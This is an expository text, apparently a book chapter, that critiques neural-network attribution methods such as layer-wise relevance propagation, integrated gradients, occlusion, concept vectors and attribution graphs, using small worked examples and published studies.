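In a deep network, the pixels' contributions do not always add up to the score. Montavon and colleagues show that they add up exactly in ReLU networks without biases, the constants that most networks add to their weighted sums. In such a network, multiplying the input by a positive number multiplies the score by the same number. If a network has biases, they can account for part of the score, and the pixels' contributions then add up to a different number.

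Montavon and colleagues also tried the method on a network for handwritten digits. Negative values made up 38% of the total, which they considered far more than the share of pixels that counted against the digit. They attribute this to the implicit comparison with a nearly blank image, which is too unlike the digit for the comparison to mean much. Their diagnosis is plausible, but nobody has an independent measure of how much of a digit counts against its class, so 38% can only be judged too high by eye.

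### Layer-wise relevance propagation

LRP starts with the class score at the output and distributes it backwards through the network, one layer at a time, until it reaches the pixels. The amount that arrives at a unit or a pixel is its relevance $R$. The method's central requirement is that the total stays the same in every layer:

$$\sum_{i \in \text{pixels}} R_i = \dots = \sum_{j} R_j = \sum_{k} R_k = \dots = f(x)$$

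Bach, Binder and colleagues (2015), in *On Pixel-Wise Explanations for Non-Linear Classifier Decisions by Layer-Wise Relevance Propagation*, introduced the method and intended positive relevance to mean evidence for the class and negative relevance to mean evidence against it. The simplest rule passes relevance from a unit $k$ to the units $j$ in the layer below according to how much each of them added to $k$'s weighted sum. If $x_j$ is the output of unit $j$ and $w_{jk}$ is the weight of its connection to $k$, then

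$$R_j = \sum_k \frac{x_j w_{jk}}{\sum_{i} x_i w_{ik}}\, R_k$$

The three-input example has only one layer. The terms of the weighted sum are 4, −2 and 0, which total 2, so $a$ receives 4/2 of the score, $b$ receives −2/2 and $c$ receives nothing. The relevances are (4, −2, 0), the same as with gradient times input.

*Not Just a Black Box* (2016) shows that simple LRP reduces to gradient times input when all the activation functions are piecewise linear, as ReLUs are, and the calculation includes the biases. LRP's backward procedure never calculates a gradient, so its inventors could also recommend it for networks that have none. But in many image classifiers of the time, the resulting map is a signed gradient map multiplied by the image. A critic who prefers simple LRP to gradient maps in such a network is therefore objecting to the missing signs and the missing multiplication, not to the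 use of derivatives.

The simple rule becomes unstable when positive and negative terms nearly cancel. If a unit's inputs add 4 and −3.9, the total is only 0.1, and the rule multiplies the unit's relevance by 40 for one input and by −39 for the other. Adding a small constant to the denominator prevents this, but then the total relevance no longer stays exactly the same. The alpha-beta rule avoids the problem by distributing relevance among the positive and the negative terms separately. With $z_{jk} = x_j w_{jk}$, and $z^+$ and $z^-$ for the positive and negative terms, it is

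$$R_j = \sum_k \left(\alpha\, \frac{z_{jk}^+}{\sum_i z_{ik}^+} - \beta\, \frac{z_{jk}^-}{\sum_i z_{ik}^-}\right) R_k, \qquad \alpha - \beta = 1$$

The condition $\alpha - \beta = 1$ keeps the total constant, but the user can still choose how much negative relevance the map contains. In the example, $a$ gets $2\alpha$ and $b$ gets $-2\beta$.

| Method | $a$ (present) | $b$ (present) | $c$ (absent) | Sum |
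|---|---|---|---|---|
| Derivative | 4 | −2 | 5 | 7 |
| Magnitude of derivative | 4 | 2 | 5 | 11 |
| Gradient times input, simple LRP | 4 | −2 | 0 | 2 |
| LRP, α = 1, β = 0 | 2 | 0 | 0 | 2 |
| LRP, α = 2, β = 1 | 4 | −2 | 0 | 2 |
| LRP, α = 3, β = 2 | 6 | −4 | 0 | 2 |
| Score split by size of term | 1.33 | 0.67 | 0 | 2 |

The last row, adapted from a counterexample by Bach and colleagues, divides the score in proportion to the size of each term, ignoring the signs. Each of the last five rows adds up to the score, yet $b$ ranges from strong evidence against to mild evidence for. Bach and colleagues state that a constant total guarantees neither a unique map nor a meaningful one, and they describe LRP as a set of constraints that many rules satisfy.

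The choice of α also matters in real networks. On Montavon and colleagues' handwritten digits, LRP with α = 1 produced no negative relevance. With α = 2, negative values made up 5% of the total and appeared in sensible places, such as a gap in the upper loop of an eight. With α = 3, they rose to 30% and seemed randomly scattered. Montavon and colleagues preferred α = 2 for this network, but they generally advise starting with rules that use α = 1 in the hidden layers and changing to α = 2 if the user needs negative relevance or the heatmap is too diffuse. Anyone who follows this advice gets a map with no negative values by default. Its values are shares of the score, unlike those of a gradient map, but it doesn't show evidence against the class either.

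In *Layer-Wise Relevance Propagation for Explaining Deep Neural Network Decisions*, Böhle, Eitel and colleagues (2019) trained a network to distinguish the brain scans of people with Alzheimer's disease from those of healthy people. They wanted to know which parts of a particular patient's scan were evidence for the disease, rather than which changes to the scan would alter the output most. They focused on LRP with β = 0, which likewise shows only positive contributions, because early damage can be confined to small areas and a higher β reduces the relevance of damaged tissue close to healthy tissue. This is reasonable for finding damage, but a doctor who doubts the diagnosis would presumably also want to see which areas lowered the network's score for the disease.

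Böhle and colleagues compared LRP with guided backpropagation, a modified gradient method that discards negative values at every ReLU during the backward pass. Their comparison therefore provides little evidence about how LRP would perform against a signed gradient map or an occlusion map.

### Saturation and integrated gradients

Gradient times input and simple LRP share a weakness that multiplication by the input cannot repair. Shrikumar, Greenside and Kundaje (2017), in *Learning Important Features Through Propagating Activation Differences*, demonstrate it with a small network that computes

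$$S = 1 - \max(0,\; 1 - a - b)$$

At $a = b = 1$ the ReLU is off and the score is 1. Both derivatives are zero, because a small change in either input does not turn the ReLU on. Setting either input alone to 0 leaves the score at 1, but setting both to 0 turns the ReLU on and lowers the score to 0.

The gradient map and the single-feature occlusion map are therefore both empty. Gradient times input is empty too, because the derivatives it multiplies are zero, and simple LRP assigns the entire score to the constant 1. In the four-pixel image, either of two bright pixels could nearly make up for the loss of the other, and here the compensation is complete. The same might happen with a photograph of two dogs if either dog is enough for a high score.

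One solution is to follow the score all the way from a baseline to the input, instead of examining it only at the end. Sundararajan, Taly and Yan (2017), in *Axiomatic Attribution for Deep Networks*, do this with integrated gradients. For an input $x$, a baseline $x'$ and an output $F$, the contribution of input $i$ is

$$\text{IG}_i(x) = (x_i - x'_i) \int_0^1 \frac{\partial F\left(x' + t\,(x - x')\right)}{\partial x_i}\, dt$$

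The integral averages the derivative along a straight line from the baseline to the input. For an image network with a black baseline, this means gradually brightening the picture from black and averaging the gradients along the way. Sundararajan and colleagues needed 20 to 300 runs of the network to do this.

In the saturated example with a baseline of $a = b = 0$, both inputs rise together from 0 to 1. Each derivative is 1 over the first half of the path, while the ReLU is on, and 0 over the second half, while it is off. The average is 0.5, so $a$ and $b$ each receive a contribution of 0.5, and these add up to the score of 1. On the four-pixel image, integrated gradients with a black baseline give about 2.1, 1.9, −1.0 and 0.6, which add up to the score of 3.6. The first two pixels, which were zero in the gradient map, are now the largest contributors.

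These sums illustrate a property known as completeness:

$$\sum_{i} \text{IG}_i(x) = F(x) - F(x')$$

The contributions always add up to the difference between the output for the input and the output for the baseline. *Four Axiomatic Characterizations of the Integrated Gradients Attribution Method* (2023) argues that this property, completeness, gives the size and sign of a contribution their meaning. A value of −2 means that the method attributes to that input a decrease of 2 in the output relative to the baseline. A brightness of 2 on a map of absolute derivatives has no such interpretation.

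Shrikumar and colleagues' own method, DeepLIFT, also compares the input with a baseline, but it replaces each derivative with the ratio of two finite differences and needs only one backward pass. Its basic rule for ReLUs also gives 0.5 for each input in the saturated example.

Two methods can both satisfy completeness and still divide the output differently among the inputs. Sundararajan and colleagues consider a function that outputs the smaller of two inputs, with inputs of 1 and 3 and a baseline of zero for both. Integrated gradients assign the whole output of 1 to the smaller input. Shapley values, a method from economics that adds the inputs in every possible order and averages the effects, assign 0.5 to each. Sundararajan and colleagues concede that preferring one result seems somewhat subjective. Sarpong and Commey argue more generally that asking which of two such explanations is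 correct usually amounts to asking which formal properties one prefers.

### Do signed sensitivity maps meet the objection?

Gradients and occlusion differences already have signs, and keeping them in the map easily answers the complaint that signs are missing. The objection to unipolar maps therefore applies to a common way of drawing sensitivity maps rather than to sensitivity itself.

Signed gradients can work well where an increase in an input always means the same thing. *Data, Numbers, and Geometry* (2026) describes a network that sorts mathematical curves into two classes from one number for each prime. For each class, the tutorial averages the signed derivatives of the class score over the curves that the network put in that class. The two averages are nearly opposite, positive for one class where they are negative for the other, so using magnitudes would have made them look the same.

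For photographs, the sign is harder to interpret. Samek and colleagues noted in 2015 that the gradient gives a direction in colour space that raises the score, but does not directly show whether a region contains evidence for or against the class. Suppose the score in the earlier black cat example depends on a single pixel of fur with brightness $x$, as $S = 3(1 - x)$. If the pixel is completely black ($x = 0$), the score is at its maximum of 3 even though the derivative is −3.

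Occlusion differences are closer to contributions. When the score is linear and each patch covers one input, the drop in the score equals the contribution that integrated gradients would give with the patch colour as the baseline. In the example $4a - 2b + 5c$, setting each feature to zero in turn gives drops of 4, −2 and 0. When inputs interact, the drops no longer add up to the score. They sum to 0 in the saturated example and to 2 for the function that outputs the smaller of two inputs, although the score is 1 in both cases. The complaint about signs therefore doesn't apply to occlusion maps, and the complaint about absent features mostly doesn't either, but the values in these maps can't be read as shares of the score.

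### Contributions depend on the baseline

The black cat example is also a problem for methods that measure contributions. Gradient times input gives the black pixel a value of 0 because its brightness is 0. Integrated gradients also give it 0 with a black baseline, but 3 with a white one. A contribution has a definite sign only relative to a baseline, which someone has to choose.

In the three-input example, zero seemed the natural baseline because it meant that a feature was absent. A grey baseline of 0.5 for each feature changes the contributions from (4, −2, 0) to (2, −1, −2.5). They now add up to −1.5, which is the input's score of 2 minus the baseline's score of 3.5. Feature $c$ again has the largest contribution, this time as evidence against the class, because the input has less of $c$ than the baseline does.

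Absent features can also count as evidence. Samek and colleagues' 2015 paper gives the example of a handwritten three, where the missing stroke on the left side is strong evidence that the digit is a three and not an eight. If the background is black and the network stores black as zero, gradient times input can only give the gap a value of zero. Montavon and colleagues describe an LRP rule for the first layer that takes the darkest and brightest possible pixel values into account, so a black pixel can receive relevance where ink would have counted against the class.

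Shrikumar and colleagues advise users to ask what they want to measure differences against, and in some cases to compare the input with several baselines. Sundararajan and colleagues recommend checking that the baseline's output is close to zero, so that the contributions account for nearly all of the output. This check is useful, but many images can pass it.

LRP's proponents present it as explaining a score relative to a neutral state, in which the score is zero and the classifier favours neither answer. The explanation therefore has a baseline even though the user doesn't supply one, and *Explainable AI for Geoscientific Regression* (2026) classes LRP among the methods with an implicit baseline. The same paper describes sensitivity and contribution as suited to different purposes, which seems right. It describes LRP as more suitable for checking which variables a model relies on than for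 diagnosing the instability of a physical system.

There is also a mathematical reason not to expect one map to serve both purposes. *Full-Gradient Representation for Neural Network Visualization* (2019) proves that for piecewise-linear functions, no map with one value per input can in general be complete and stay the same wherever the function has the same slopes. A linear model has one weight per input and a constant, which is one number more than the map can hold. In the three-input example, raising $c$ from 0 to 1 leaves the derivatives at 4, −2 and 5 but raises the score from 2 to 7, and a fixed set of three values cannot add up to both scores.

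### LRP rules that ignore later layers

A map meant to show evidence for a class should change when it is computed for a different class. Sixt, Granz and Landgraf (2019) found in *When Explanations Lie* that the maps from several LRP rules hardly change. For one photograph, LRP with α = 1 produced almost identical maps for "Persian cat" and "King Charles spaniel".

They trace this to the absence of negative values. With α = 1, each layer distributes relevance in non-negative shares, and repeating this evens out differences in where the relevance started. Suppose every layer has two units, and each unit passes 60% of its relevance to the unit on the same side in the next layer and 40% to the other. Relevance that starts at the left unit is split 60 to 40 after one layer, 52 to 48 after two and 50.4 to 49.6 after three. Relevance that starts at the right unit is split the other way round. After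 three layers, the starting point changes each unit's share by less than one percentage point. The total stays constant, so checking the conservation rule does not reveal this loss of information.

The last layers of a classifier separate one class from another, so a map that loses the information in those layers cannot explain why the network chose one class over the other. Sixt and colleagues proved that, under fairly general conditions, a long chain of such layers approaches a single fixed pattern, which the later layers can only make stronger or weaker. They then compared maps for the correct class with maps for a randomly chosen class, using 200 ImageNet photographs. On an image similarity scale where 1 means identical, the two maps scored very close to 1 for the affected methods and between 0.4 and 0.8 for the others.

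Setting α = 2 and β = 1, the values Montavon and colleagues recommend when negative relevance is needed, did not fix the problem. Much larger values did, but they made the maps noisy. The problem did not affect simple LRP or DeepLIFT. Some researchers use the simple rule for the final layers and the alpha-beta rule for the convolutional layers below. In one of the networks Sixt and colleagues tested, this combination made the maps respond to changes in the later layers, but mainly by making whole areas brighter or darker without changing the details inside them.

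The affected maps may still be useful. Sixt and colleagues suggest that ignoring the later layers may do little harm in the Alzheimer's study, because local features are enough to predict the disease and the scans contain little conflicting evidence. *Unifying Perplexing Behaviors in Modified BP Attributions through Alignment Perspective* (2025) proposes that maps from this family of methods show the information a network uses in its decision instead of scoring each input. On that reading, the maps may be informative, but they can't separate evidence for a decision from evidence against it, and that separation was the original reason for preferring LRP. LRP's better results in deletion tests don't show that it makes this separation, because a map can rank influential regions correctly and still get their signs wrong.

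The α = 1 rule can even give an input the wrong sign. Suppose that a network computes the score $4a - 2b + 5c$ in two steps:

$$u = \max(0,\; 4a + b + 5c), \qquad v = \max(0,\; 3b), \qquad S = u - v$$

As long as no input is negative, this gives the same score as before. At $a = b = 1$ and $c = 0$, the values are $u = 5$, $v = 3$ and $S = 2$. LRP with α = 1 assigns both points of relevance to $u$ and none to $v$. It then divides them between $a$ and $b$ in the ratio 4 to 1, so $a$ receives 1.6 and $b$ receives 0.4. Although $b$ lowers the score, it now appears as mild support, whereas it received 0 when the network computed the same score in one step.

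Sundararajan and colleagues object to LRP on these grounds, arguing that two networks with the same output for every input should get the same contributions. Gradients and integrated gradients meet this requirement. A value of 0.4 for $b$ does not reveal how the networks' internal calculations differ, even if that difference is worth knowing about.

The correct contribution of −2 also hides two opposing effects, since the feature $b$ adds 1 point to the score through $u$ and removes 3 through $v$. *Hidden Conflicts in Neural Networks and Their Implications for Explainability* (2023) argues that gradient-based methods, in which it includes LRP, DeepLIFT and integrated gradients, generally cannot capture conflicts between features accurately. In this small network the conflict is within a single feature, and a signed map shows only the net result.

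## The objection that one number per pixel does not show how the network works

A heatmap whose values have the right signs and add up to the class score can still leave out most of what happens between the pixels and the score. If the area over a dog's ear is bright, the network may have responded to the ear's shape, its colour or the texture of the fur. The ear may have raised the score by itself or only in combination with a snout. One number per pixel is not enough to distinguish these cases, so the objection applies to contribution maps, such as those of LRP, as much as to sensitivity maps.

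### Different functions with the same map

Suppose a zebra classifier has only two inputs. Input $a$ is 1 if the animal has stripes and $b$ is 1 if it has the outline of a horse, and each is 0 otherwise. One version of the classifier multiplies the inputs, a second adds them and subtracts 1, and a third applies a ReLU to the second version's output. The table compares the three at $a = b = 1$. Covering an input sets it to 0.

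| Class score | Score | Derivatives | Drop, $a$ covered | Drop, $b$ covered | Drop, both covered |
|---|---|---|---|---|---|
| $a \times b$ | 1 | 1, 1 | 1 | 1 | 1 |
| $a + b - 1$ | 1 | 1, 1 | 1 | 1 | 2 |
| $\max(0,\; a + b - 1)$ | 1 | 1, 1 | 1 | 1 | 1 |

The first two versions have the same score, gradient map and occlusion map, but they work differently. The product requires both features, so once the stripes are gone, removing the outline doesn't lower the score any further. In the sum, each feature adds one point whether or not the other is present. Only covering both inputs together distinguishes the two versions, because the score then drops by 1 for the product and by 2 for the sum.

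Restoring signs doesn't help, because every value is already positive. Gradient times input also gives (1, 1) for both the product and the sum. Integrated gradients with a baseline of zero separate them, giving each input 0.5 for the product and 1 for the sum. But they also give 0.5 to each input of the average $(a + b)/2$, where neither input's effect depends on the other. The Sobol indices of Fel and colleagues work better here because they use two numbers per region. If each input is 0 or 1 with equal probability, its first-order and total indices are 1/3 and 2/3 for the product, but both are 1/2 for the sum.

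### The husky and the flute

The computer scientist Cynthia Rudin gives the best-known statement of the objection in *Stop Explaining Black Box Machine Learning Models for High Stakes Decisions* (2018). She argues that knowing which part of an image a network uses does not tell the user what the network does with that part. She shows a photograph of a dog with two heatmaps, one for the class "Siberian husky" and one for "transverse flute". The maps look essentially the same, so the first is no better an explanation of why the image might contain a husky than the second is of why it might contain a flute.

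Rudin also criticises showing heatmaps only for the correct class. A reader who sees a bright patch on the husky's face will probably conclude that the network recognised the face, but would be less sure if the map for "flute" highlighted the same patch. According to Rudin, maps for different classes often look alike because they tend to highlight edges. Even a model that is always wrong could have identical maps for all classes. *The Secrets of Machine Learning* (2019) repeats the husky example and concludes that explanations of this kind are often difficult to use.

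The figure is weak evidence about sensitivity maps. It shows one photograph, and its heatmaps are labeled "attention maps" with no mention of the method that produced them. Two maps can also look alike for several reasons. Some methods, including the LRP rules that Sixt and colleagues studied, produce maps that barely depend on the class. Or the network may be sensitive to the same pixels for both classes, for instance because a dog's face raises the husky score and lowers the flute score. A unipolar map cannot show that these effects are opposite.

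*Interpreting Deep Neural Networks with Nonlinear Saliency Maps* (Rosenzweig, Cvetković and Rosenzweig, 2021) gives a similar example using plain gradient maps. For a photograph of two dogs, the network gave "English springer" a probability of 99.98% and "Border collie" 0.01%. The most sensitive 5% of pixels in each breed's map covered both dogs about equally.

Some of this similarity may come from the choice of output. In a classifier with only two classes, the probabilities add up to 1, so their derivatives are exact opposites and their unipolar maps are identical however the network works. The two breeds were the most probable classes for this photograph, so maps of their probabilities would tend to resemble each other for the same reason. Signed maps of the class scores would be a fairer test.

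Rosenzweig and colleagues attribute the problem to the gradient being only a linear approximation. Their alternative blurs the least sensitive pixels, adjusts the others slightly to favour the chosen class, recomputes the gradient and repeats. The resulting maps assigned the front dog to "English springer" and the back dog to "Border collie", although the team thought both were springers. The method separates the classes, but it alters the image until the network assigns it to the chosen class with high probability. The maps may therefore show which dog the network could most easily mistake for a collie after editing, rather than what produced the 0.01% in the original photograph. The comparison also rests on very few images.

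Rudin proposes building networks whose calculations people can follow. She describes one that compares parts of a bird photograph with parts of training images, such as a typical head or throat of a clay-coloured sparrow. The class score is a weighted sum of these similarities. Heatmaps show which part of the photograph resembles each training example, and the examples indicate what the network found there. She reports that such networks are about as accurate as the ordinary networks they derive from. The weighted sum is easy to follow, but a deep network still computes the similarities, and the heatmaps show which parts are similar to the training examples, not why the network scores them as similar.

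### Strong features and important regions

In the photograph of the car, the strongest internal feature responded to the writing, although the wheel mattered most for the class. Zeiler and Fergus found the same mismatch in a photograph containing several objects. The strongest feature responded to people's faces, but covering the dog had the largest effect on the probability of the correct class. They explain that the classifier uses many features, not just the strongest. The occlusion map showed that the dog was important, but finding out which features made it important would have required tracing their effects through the later layers.

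Occlusion can also reveal something about internal features if the experimenter records more than the class probability. Zeiler and Fergus covered the same part of the face, such as the left eye, in five photographs of dogs. They noted which features in a layer rose and which fell for each dog, then measured how often these changes disagreed between dogs. In the fifth layer, disagreement was 0.067 to 0.079 for the eyes and nose, compared with 0.107 for randomly chosen parts of the dog. The network thus seemed to treat a left eye as the same kind of thing in different photographs. In the seventh layer the difference almost disappeared, perhaps because the upper layers distinguish breeds. Five dogs are a small sample, but the experiment measures how consistently internal features respond, which no map of the class score shows.

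### Several maps instead of one

One reply to the objection is to keep using gradients but extract more than one map from them. *Principal Sensitivity Analysis* does this for a whole dataset. It starts from the standard map, which averages the squared derivative for each pixel over many images. That map considers one pixel at a time, so it can't show which combinations of pixels have a strong effect together.

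The method therefore asks how sensitive the classifier is to changing all the pixels in fixed proportions. These proportions form a list of numbers $v$, one per pixel, scaled so that their squares add up to 1. If $r(x)$ is the gradient at image $x$, the average squared sensitivity in direction $v$ is

$$s(v) = \mathbb{E}\left[\left(v^{T} r(x)\right)^2\right] = v^{T} K v, \qquad K = \mathbb{E}\left[r(x)\, r(x)^{T}\right]$$

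The matrix $K$ is the covariance matrix of the gradients, computed without subtracting their mean. Its entry in row $i$ and column $j$ is the average product of the derivatives for pixels $i$ and $j$. The diagonal entries are the average squared derivatives, so they reproduce the standard map. The off-diagonal entries show which derivatives tend to be large together, and whether their signs tend to be the same or opposite.

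The most sensitive direction is the $v$ that makes $v^{T}Kv$ as large as possible. At the maximum, turning $v$ slightly must leave the value unchanged, and this happens only if multiplying $v$ by $K$ changes its length but not its direction:

$$K v = \lambda v$$

A vector with this property is an eigenvector of $K$, and $\lambda$ is its eigenvalue. Since $v^{T}Kv$ then equals $\lambda$, the best choice is the eigenvector with the largest eigenvalue. This eigenvector, drawn as a picture, is the first principal sensitivity map. Each later map shows the most sensitive direction at right angles to all the earlier ones. Reversing all the signs in a map gives an equally good solution, so a sign only has meaning relative to the other signs in the same map.

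The zebra classifiers show what the extra maps add. If $a$ and $b$ are each 0 or 1 at equal odds, the matrices are

$$K_{a \times b} = \begin{pmatrix} 1/2 & 1/4 \\ 1/4 & 1/2 \end{pmatrix}, \qquad K_{a+b-1} = \begin{pmatrix} 1 & 1 \\ 1 & 1 \end{pmatrix}$$

In both cases the first map gives the inputs equal weight with the same sign. The second eigenvalue is 0 for the sum, because the gradient is the same for every input, and 1/4 for the product, because the effect of each feature depends on the other. But a nonzero second eigenvalue does not prove that features interact. The function $a^2 + b^2$ can also produce one, because its slopes change.

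In the experiment with artificial numerals, the third map for "nine" was more useful than the first for telling nines from fours. It was especially strong at the top edge, the only place where the two numerals differ. About ten of the 784 possible maps accounted for most of the sensitivity in such two-way comparisons. But these numerals all had the same position and shape, apart from noise. With real handwriting, a given pixel can fall on a stroke in one image and on the background in the next, and the maps showed little except that the outer border is useless. This problem would presumably be much worse for photographs of dogs in different poses.

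Brain scans suit the method better because researchers can align them. Koyamada, Shikauchi and colleagues (2015), in *Deep learning of fMRI big data*, reduced each scan to the average activity in 116 anatomical regions, so each input represented the same region in every person. They trained networks to recognise which of seven kinds of task a person was doing, such as listening to a story or moving a finger. Their best network was right for 50.7% of scans from people it had not seen in training, compared with 20.9% for always choosing the most common task. They then used principal sensitivity analysis to find combinations of regions that mattered across people, and reported some links to known patterns of connected brain activity. These maps still describe the classifier's average behaviour, not how it classified one person's scan.

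Second derivatives are another way to look for combinations in a single image. They measure how the derivative for one input changes when another input changes. The second derivative with respect to $a$ and $b$ is 1 for the product $a \times b$ and 0 for the sum, so it distinguishes the two. But it misses the combination in the third version of the zebra classifier, $\max(0, a + b - 1)$, which also needs both features. The ReLU is on at $a = b = 1$, so the function is linear there and its second derivative is 0. Class scores in ReLU networks are piecewise linear, so their second derivatives are 0 almost everywhere and a second-order map would be blank.

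Finite changes avoid this problem. Writing $S(a, b)$ for the score, one can calculate

$$S(1,1) - S(0,1) - S(1,0) + S(0,0)$$

which is 1 for the product, 0 for the sum and 1 for the ReLU version. For an image divided into 11 by 11 regions, this requires covering 7,260 pairs, and for single pixels of a 224 by 224 image there are about 1.26 billion pairs. The result is no longer one picture, and it leaves out effects that need three or more regions. Zeiler and Fergus raise a related objection to using second derivatives to describe which changes an internal unit tolerates. In the higher layers, they argue, these are too complex for a quadratic approximation.

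### Maps and scores for concepts

Even with more numbers per pixel, the user still has to work out what the network detected. *Interpretability Beyond Feature Attribution* (Kim, Wattenberg and colleagues, 2017) explains networks in terms of concepts such as "striped" instead of pixels. The user runs pictures of striped things and random pictures through the network, then trains a linear classifier to separate the two sets using the activity in one chosen layer. The concept activation vector is the direction at right angles to the classifier's boundary, pointing towards the striped pictures.

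If $f(x)$ is the layer's activity for image $x$, $h_c$ is the class score as a function of that activity and $v$ is the concept vector, the sensitivity to the concept is

$$\nabla h_c\left(f(x)\right) \cdot v$$

This is an ordinary derivative, but it measures the effect of making the internal activity slightly more "striped" instead of a pixel slightly brighter. A summary score is the share of images in a class for which the derivative is positive. A score of 0.9 for "striped" and "zebra" would mean that the concept raised the class score for 90% of zebra images.

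Even a meaningless set of pictures produces a vector, so Kim and colleagues repeat the procedure with different random pictures, typically 500 times, and discard concepts whose scores don't differ reliably from 0.5. In one network, this discarded "dotted" for zebra images despite its high score and kept "striped". The method also showed that "red" mattered for fire engines and "female" for aprons. A heatmap could hardly have revealed the link between "female" and aprons, since "female" is not a region of the image.

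Kim and colleagues checked the method against a known answer by training four networks on photographs of zebras, cabs and cucumbers with captions written on them. The share of correct captions differed between networks, so a network could learn to rely on the caption, the picture or both. Testing the networks on photographs without captions showed how much they needed the picture, and the concept scores matched this closely. The researchers also asked 50 people to look at heatmaps from SmoothGrad and integrated gradients and rate how important the picture and the caption were. They were right 52% of the time, compared with 50% for guessing. The caption occupied its own part of the image, so people could not reliably tell from these heatmaps even where the important information was. The experiment did not test plain gradient maps or occlusion maps.

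Concept vectors can also be ambiguous. When Kim and colleagues sorted pictures of stripes by their similarity to the concept "CEO", the top three showed pinstripes. The similarity may reflect the suits in the example pictures more than anything about chief executives, in which case a high score for "CEO" might mean that the class depends on suits. Users also have to think of a concept before they can test it. The score for a concept is still a sensitivity. If $a$ and $b$ were concepts inside the network instead of inputs, their product and their sum would still have the same derivatives at $a = b = 1$.

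Concept relevance propagation works without the user suggesting concepts. In *From Attribution Maps to Human-Understandable Explanations through Concept Relevance Propagation*, Achtibat, Dreyer and colleagues (2022) point out that an ordinary heatmap adds together many processes in the network that use the same pixels. To separate them, they run LRP backwards from the class score and, at a chosen layer, let relevance through only one channel, a group of units that respond to the same feature at different positions. This gives each channel its own heatmap, whose values add up to the channel's contribution to the class score. To show what a channel detects, they find other images in which it was highly relevant. They choose these by relevance instead of activity because a feature can be active without being useful for the classification, as the writing on the car may have been.

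They illustrate the gain with a northern flicker, a woodpecker with a spotted breast. An ordinary heatmap highlighted the head, particularly the black eye and a red stripe. It did not show whether colour or shape mattered, and ordinary heatmaps highlighted the head or upper body for almost every bird. The separate maps included one channel for red spots, one for black eyes and two for dots. The most relevant feature was the dotted texture on the body. The red channel also responded to a red stripe in the tail feathers.

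The method can also follow relevance between channels. For a photograph of a bee-eater (a brightly coloured bird), a channel that Achtibat and colleagues call "animal on branch" received relevance from lower channels for horizontal wood and colourful feathers. This comes closer to showing how the network combines what it detects, but we cannot tell from how the relevance is divided whether the channel needed both wood and feathers. The researchers acknowledge that the channel names are their own interpretations of the example images. As with LRP, the results also depend on the choice of rule.

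### Attribution graphs

Attribution graphs, which come from research on language models, go further by representing the steps between input and output as a network of signed effects. Ameisen, Lindsey and colleagues at Anthropic, the company that makes the Claude models, developed them in *Circuit Tracing* (2025). Single units in a language model often respond to several unrelated things, so they make poor building blocks for an explanation. The researchers therefore trained a substitute for the model's multi-layer perceptrons, called a cross-layer transcoder. It imitates their output using many features, of which only about a hundred are active for each token. People can often name what a feature responds to.

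For a given prompt, the method adds correction terms so that the substitute's calculations match the original model's exactly. It also holds fixed the model's attention patterns, which determine how information moves between tokens, and a scaling step called normalisation. The effect of one feature on the next feature's input is then linear. If the source feature $s$ has activity $a_s$, and $w_{s \to t}$ is the derivative of the target's input with respect to that activity, the effect is

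$$A_{s \to t} = a_s\, w_{s \to t}$$

This is gradient times input, applied between internal features instead of between pixels and a class score. If the source feature has an activity of 2 and the derivative is −0.5, the effect is −1, so the source inhibits the target. The effects arriving at a feature add up to its total input. A pruning step then removes about nine-tenths of the features in the graph while losing about 20% of the behaviour the graph explains.

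In one example, an 18-layer model completes the prompt "Fact: Michael Jordan plays the sport of" with "basketball". The graph contains two main paths. One starts from "plays" and "sport" and promotes the names of sports in general, including football. The other starts from "Michael Jordan" and promotes basketball while inhibiting football. A heatmap over the words could mark "Jordan" and "sport" as important, but it would not show that "sport" selects the kind of answer and "Jordan" selects the answer itself. Ameisen and colleagues tested the two paths by suppressing each one's group of features in the original model. Suppressing either group strongly affected the score for "basketball" but had less effect on the other group, as expected if the paths run in parallel.

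They also found parallel paths for arithmetic. When Claude 3.5 Haiku adds 36 and 59, one path computes the last digit and others estimate the size of the sum. Suppressing the features for a final 6 changed the answer from 95 to 98, which is still about the right size but has the last digit of 9 + 9. By the same reasoning, suppressing the features for a final 9 should have given 92, because 6 + 6 ends in 2, but it gave 91. They could use the graph to identify a separable part of the calculation, but not to fully predict the effect of changing it.

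The edges of a graph also leave some of the ambiguity of the zebra classifiers unresolved, because features with the same edges can respond differently when a source is suppressed. Features in the substitute stay off below a threshold. Suppose one feature outputs $a + b$ only if the sum is above 1.5, and another outputs $a + b$ whenever the sum is above zero. At $a = b = 1$, both features receive an effect of 1 from each source, but suppressing $a$ switches the first off and halves the output of the second.

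Ameisen and colleagues describe larger omissions. Because the method holds attention fixed, it doesn't explain why the model moved information from one place to another. When Claude 3.5 Haiku answered a multiple-choice question about the end of the Second World War, the graph traced the answer "B" to a feature marking the right option, but didn't show how the model identified 1945 as correct. The graphs also omit inactive features by default, even though an answer may depend on one feature switching another off. The correction terms are also unexplained. For a request disguised with scrambled spelling and capital letters, these terms made up almost all of the graph at the disguised words, and nobody could trace why the model refused.

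More basically, the substitute may not work the same way as the model. Without the correction terms, the largest substitute for the 18-layer model produced the same next token as the model on 50% of test prompts. The corrections make the outputs match, but two systems can give the same output by different means, as the zebra classifiers do. The suppression experiments provide some independent evidence, but they are coarse because the researchers usually changed several features at once, at whichever layers had the largest effect. Their predictions were reasonably good for effects a few layers later and much worse for effects many layers later. Anthropic's *Open-sourcing circuit tracing tools* (2025) accordingly claims only that the graphs "(partially) reveal" the steps a model took.

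In 2026, researchers extended the approach to models that handle images. *Circuit Tracing in Vision-Language Models* (2026) builds attribution graphs for models that take both pictures and text, and relies on human experts to derive the final circuit from each graph. *DifFRACT* (2026) applies transcoders to FLUX.1, an image generator. In six comparisons, the transcoders reproduced the output of parts of the model about as accurately as sparse autoencoders with the same number of active features, or slightly better. Sparse autoencoders also break activity into features, but do not provide the links between them that a graph needs. The comparisons suggest that transcoders can provide these links without losing accuracy. But as with language models, accurate reproduction leaves open whether the graphs show the mechanism the model uses.

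### Narrower questions

Sensitivity maps can be useful without showing how the network works. Covering the object in a picture can answer Zeiler and Fergus's question of whether a classifier relies on the object or its surroundings, without identifying any internal feature. Similarly, the maps of the product and the sum both correctly show what happens if either feature alone is removed from the picture. They are insufficient only for someone who wants to know what happens if both are removed, or how the classifier treats other pictures.

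Rudin accepts part of this defence. She says that the maps can help determine which parts of an image the classifier leaves out, and suggests that many so-called explanations should have names such as "summary statistics" or "trends". Such names would suit sensitivity maps, which summarise how an output responds to certain changes. But she concedes a little too much. A high value shows that the output depends on a region, but the classifier may also use regions with low values. In the four-pixel image, the gradient map was blank at the two pixels that mattered most when covered together.

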